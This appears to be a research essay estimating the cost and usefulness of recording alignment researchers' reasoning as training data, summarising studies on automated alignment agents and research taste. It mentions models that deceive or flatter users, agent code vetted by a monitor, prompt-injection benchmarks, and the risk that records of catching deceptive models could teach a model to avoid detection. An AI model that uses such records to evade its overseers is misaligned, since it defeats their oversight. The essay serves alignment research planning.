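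The best available figure for pay is $150 an hour, from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In that study, 28 researchers earned this rate for proposing ways to train misbehaviour out of models. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the study's problems. A second expert reviewed each proposal and could approve, fix or reject it, so experts will evidently do this kind of checking for pay.

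Estimates of how much thinking aloud slows people down come from usability testing, where people talk while they use a website or an app. MeasuringU, a usability research company, describes an experiment by Hertzum and colleagues in which people took about 37% longer when they only said their thoughts, and about 85% longer when they could also explain them. MeasuringU's *Does Thinking Aloud Affect Task Metrics?* puts the slowdown at about 20% in remote tests without a moderator. Alignment research is very different from finding a fact on a website, so the slowdown for researchers could fall outside this range.

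For checking, assume that the second expert sees 10% of the steps and needs 16 minutes for each, the time per step in Hard2Verify. With a slowdown of 37%, recording takes 1,370 hours and checking takes 320. The total is $253,500, or about $21 a step, close to MIRI's original offer for a step of a text adventure. Here is how the total moves when one assumption changes:

| Change | Paid hours | Total | Per step |
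|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,690 | $253,500 | $21 |
| Recording slows people by 20% | 1,520 | $228,000 | $19 |
| Recording slows people by 85% | 2,170 | $325,500 | $27 |
| A check takes 4 minutes | 1,450 | $217,500 | $18 |
| The second expert checks every step | 4,570 | $685,500 | $57 |
| One step every 15 minutes (4,000 steps) | 1,477 | $221,500 | $55 |
| The project discards 30% of the steps | 1,690 | $253,500 | $30 |
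| Pay is $96 an hour | 1,690 | $162,700 | $14 |
| Pay is $37 an hour | 1,690 | $62,400 | $5 |
| The project pays only for the slowdown and the checks | 690 | $103,500 | $9 |

Checking every step raises the total more than any other change. In the last row, researchers record work their employers already pay for. This is the most attractive saving because it doesn't require using less experienced people.

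The two lower rates of pay are stipends for people entering the field. Anthropic offers its research fellows $3,850 for a 40-hour week, about $96 an hour. MATS, a 12-week fellowship in alignment and related fields, pays $6,400 a month (about $37 an hour for a 40-hour week) and covers housing and meals. Recording trainees would make the dataset cheaper, but a model that imitates them would learn their judgment rather than that of experienced researchers.

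None of these totals includes recruitment, software, transcription or removing confidential details. Talking may also make the research worse. Thinking aloud has little effect on performance on average, but *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems* describes an experiment with two puzzles that people solve by suddenly seeing them differently. Those who had to talk as they worked solved them significantly less often than those who worked in silence. If researchers get some of their ideas this way, they should be free to stop recording while they are stuck.

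The field is large enough for a project of this size. By a rough count, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022. The count covers people at AI safety organisations, so it misses many who work on safety only part of the time. Split among 600 people, the project's 1,690 hours would be less than three hours each. A dataset with as many steps as PRM800K would cost $17 million and take about 113,000 hours, or nearly five weeks of full-time work from each of the 600.

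However, the 12,000 steps would give a model very few examples of choosing a direction, because most of them would concern details. If a project takes 500 hours (an assumption), the 1,000 hours would cover two projects. The median project in ResearchTrails has 15 visible decisions, such as changing a method or adding an experiment, so two projects might contain around 30.

### What mathematics does not prepare a project for

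The makers of a mathematics dataset can use known answers to find faulty reasoning and test whether a model has improved. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some important alignment research tasks are fuzzy and hard to supervise. An automated research programme could therefore produce convincing work that contains critical errors, leaving its developers wrongly confident that a system is safe. A dataset of alignment researchers' steps has a similar problem, because a second expert who checks the steps will approve mistakes that come from assumptions both experts share.

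Written reasons help with this because a later reader can see why a reviewer accepted a step and reconsider that decision when new evidence arrives. Forecasts would help more. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six leading models read recent papers on language processing and propose small follow-up experiments. Before any experiment ran, the model had to set a threshold for the result and give a probability of passing it. Alignment researchers could do the same, and the results would show whose expectations were accurate without anyone judging the reasoning.

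Whether a forecast passes still depends on where someone sets the threshold. Four of Kanke's proposals tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth set it at 8 and failed. All three reviewers, which were also models, read all four results as support for the idea. A record should therefore include the result and the researcher's reading of it, as well as whether the forecast passed.

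Experts who accept the same results can still disagree about what to do next. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) took directions for future work recommended in machine learning papers and paired each with a plausible direction from a similar paper. Ten people made 95 choices between these pairs after reading a summary of each project. They picked the original paper's direction 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

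The other 39% of choices may not have been mistakes, since nobody tested which direction would have worked out better. Someone could also agree with the authors without good judgment, by choosing the direction more similar to the project's description. In the full set of 80 pairs, that was the authors' direction 80% of the time, so a program that always chose it would have matched them more often than any of the eight models in the study did.

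A single rating per step, as in PRM800K, would hide this kind of disagreement. An alignment project could instead ask several experts each for a probability and a reason, as Ought did, and publish all the answers. A model trained on them could then learn where experts disagree, rather than learning only one side's answer as correct.

Recording a step every five minutes also makes little sense while an experiment runs for three days. Relay's handover notes and dated code histories suit long experiments better, because people add to them only when something changes. Chen and colleagues' study has another useful design, though it was built for AI agents. Each agent had to write a short paper on its method and the reasons for it before training a model. The system froze the text before any result existed, so the agent couldn't later adjust its reasons to suit the result.

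Researchers could do the same whenever they start, change or stop an experiment, and note the options they rejected. Suppose a dataset included 15 such decisions from each of 50 research projects. If each decision takes 20 minutes to write down and 16 minutes to check, all 750 would cost $67,500 at $150 an hour. That is about a quarter of what the 12,000 steps would cost, and the dataset would include many more choices of direction.

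Earlier datasets offer the least help with confidentiality, because most of them used public or invented problems. Recording employees automatically can expose their data. In April 2026 Meta began to record its American employees' clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots to train AI agents, according to TechRadar's *Meta is logging employees’ keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents*. It paused the programme in June after employees' data became visible throughout the company, as TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026) reports.

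Another option is to have people remove sensitive details themselves. News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training* mentions a report that OpenAI asked contractors to do this before uploading work from previous jobs. That may be practical for a spreadsheet, but the confidential part of a research record is often the reason for a decision, which the dataset needs to keep. Polymath avoided the problem by working in public. An alignment project could limit itself to research that the participants intend to publish and release the records with the papers, but it would miss much of the work inside AI companies. Records of how researchers catch deceptive models might also need to stay private permanently, since a model could learn from them how to avoid being caught.

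### Whether the data are worth collecting

The case for collecting the data is that models can already do much of the work of research but choose poorly what to work on, and published text contains little about how people choose. Kanke's study supports the claim about models. Six models from September and October 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, proposed 415 experiments based on seven papers and ranked their proposals. New instances of two of these models carried out the experiments. The same two models and one outside model then judged 194 of the experiments to be sound, valuable and new.

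A model's top-ranked experiment matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that it did better than the experiment the model had written down first. The proposals were also often predictable, with 44% appearing on lists of obvious follow-ups that models wrote after reading only the paper. For one paper, the four larger models, each working once alone and once as a team, all began with the same experiment. The sample was only seven papers. The judges were also models, so human experts might have favoured other experiments.

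The case against is that models may not need to see how people choose, because they can try many things and find out what works. Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence for this in alignment. They studied ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattering agreement with users, and measured each with three to five existing benchmarks. For each kind, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

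1. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the results of all five agents so far.
2. It proposed a training method and wrote the short paper described above.
3. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent used the score to choose its next method.

The score for a benchmark $b$ is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

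$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the winning method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

The 28 human researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, and the agents took the lead after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents would have used roughly $130 of model time by then, compared with up to $1,200 for one human proposal. (That leaves out GPUs and the initial survey.)

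Human ideas didn't help the agents, which matters more for a dataset. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's proposal and 30 without one, and the two groups ended up with similar scores. In the example they print, which is about deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea both work mainly by training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without it. On another problem, five agents started from five different human ideas and had converged on similar methods after about 20 attempts.

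The comparison favored the agents because they could learn from their scores, while the researchers had to submit a method without testing it. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which makes it look better than it is. The human contribution was a finished proposal, so the study doesn't test whether a record of how someone arrived at it would have helped.

People also chose the benchmarks, and this choice mattered. When one team of agents worked with a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), its method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but 2% and −12% on two others for the same problem. Someone had to know that one benchmark wasn't enough, because agents that learn from scores can't learn this from a misleading score.

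*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested two agents that had no such score, also based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each received the main question of an unpublished machine learning paper, six days, $3,000 of model use, and GPUs. They did all the engineering without help. The original authors graded the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6 and rejected both, giving one a 2 and the other a 1.

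The agents were weakest at deciding what to do after a setback. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours on weak evidence, and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no approach of that kind would work. One reviewer called this "a huge leap". Other AI systems repeatedly reviewed the drafts and raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents stopped with more than half their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same problems.

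Two papers can't establish much about research in general. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. The agents also had to submit something, which may have pushed them towards a weak paper. The organisers disclose that some of them already doubted that AI would soon improve itself without limit. Newer models might also do better.

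Both studies used the same model, so their results probably differ mostly because of the tasks. Agents did well when people had already decided what to measure, and badly when the agents had to decide whether to spend more time on an approach. Records of researchers' reasoning would therefore help least with problems that have good benchmarks. They are more promising for choosing what to measure and when to give up, although neither study shows that they would improve an agent's choices.

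### Small collections and imitation training

A test needs the least data. Trehan and Chopra built theirs from 19 papers. A similar test for alignment could use real decisions from a few dozen researchers, with the options they rejected as the alternatives. These would be harder to tell from the researcher's actual choice than directions taken from another paper. The test should include several experts' opinions on each decision, so that a model doesn't lose points for a reasonable disagreement.

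Rubrics, which list what a reviewer should look for and how much each fault matters, also need few examples. The AI reviewers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* listed the faults that human experts considered most damning alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. To address this, experts could spend a few days going through a few dozen reviews and marking which objections should make a researcher start again.

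Small collections can also supply examples for a model's prompt. When Gong and colleagues' model predicted the next decision in a new project, showing it the two most relevant of 19 recorded projects raised its average score from 1.33 to 1.44 out of 4. Showing it two random projects lowered the score to 1.24, and showing it all 19 made almost no difference. An example helps only if it resembles the problem at hand, so a small collection should cover many topics.

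Training a model to imitate researchers is a much larger commitment. Gong and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to predict researchers' decisions. The probability it assigned to the real decisions kept rising during training, but the predictions it generated stopped improving after three passes through the data. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for resembling what the researchers did, and raised its score on projects it had not seen from 1.20 to 1.51. The test used the same measure as the reward, so the model became better at predicting what researchers do, but not necessarily at doing research.

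It is uncertain how much data imitation needs. Lu and colleagues improved a small model's ideas with 1,000 examples from AI agents' logs, while Du and colleagues' 50 human solutions taught a model little. If a model has to be trained on choices of direction from hundreds of projects, continuous recording becomes very expensive. At 500 hours per project and a slowdown of 37%, recording as many projects as ResearchTrails contains would cost about $62 million at $150 an hour. Paying only for the extra hours would cost about $17 million. Neither figure includes checking the recorded steps.
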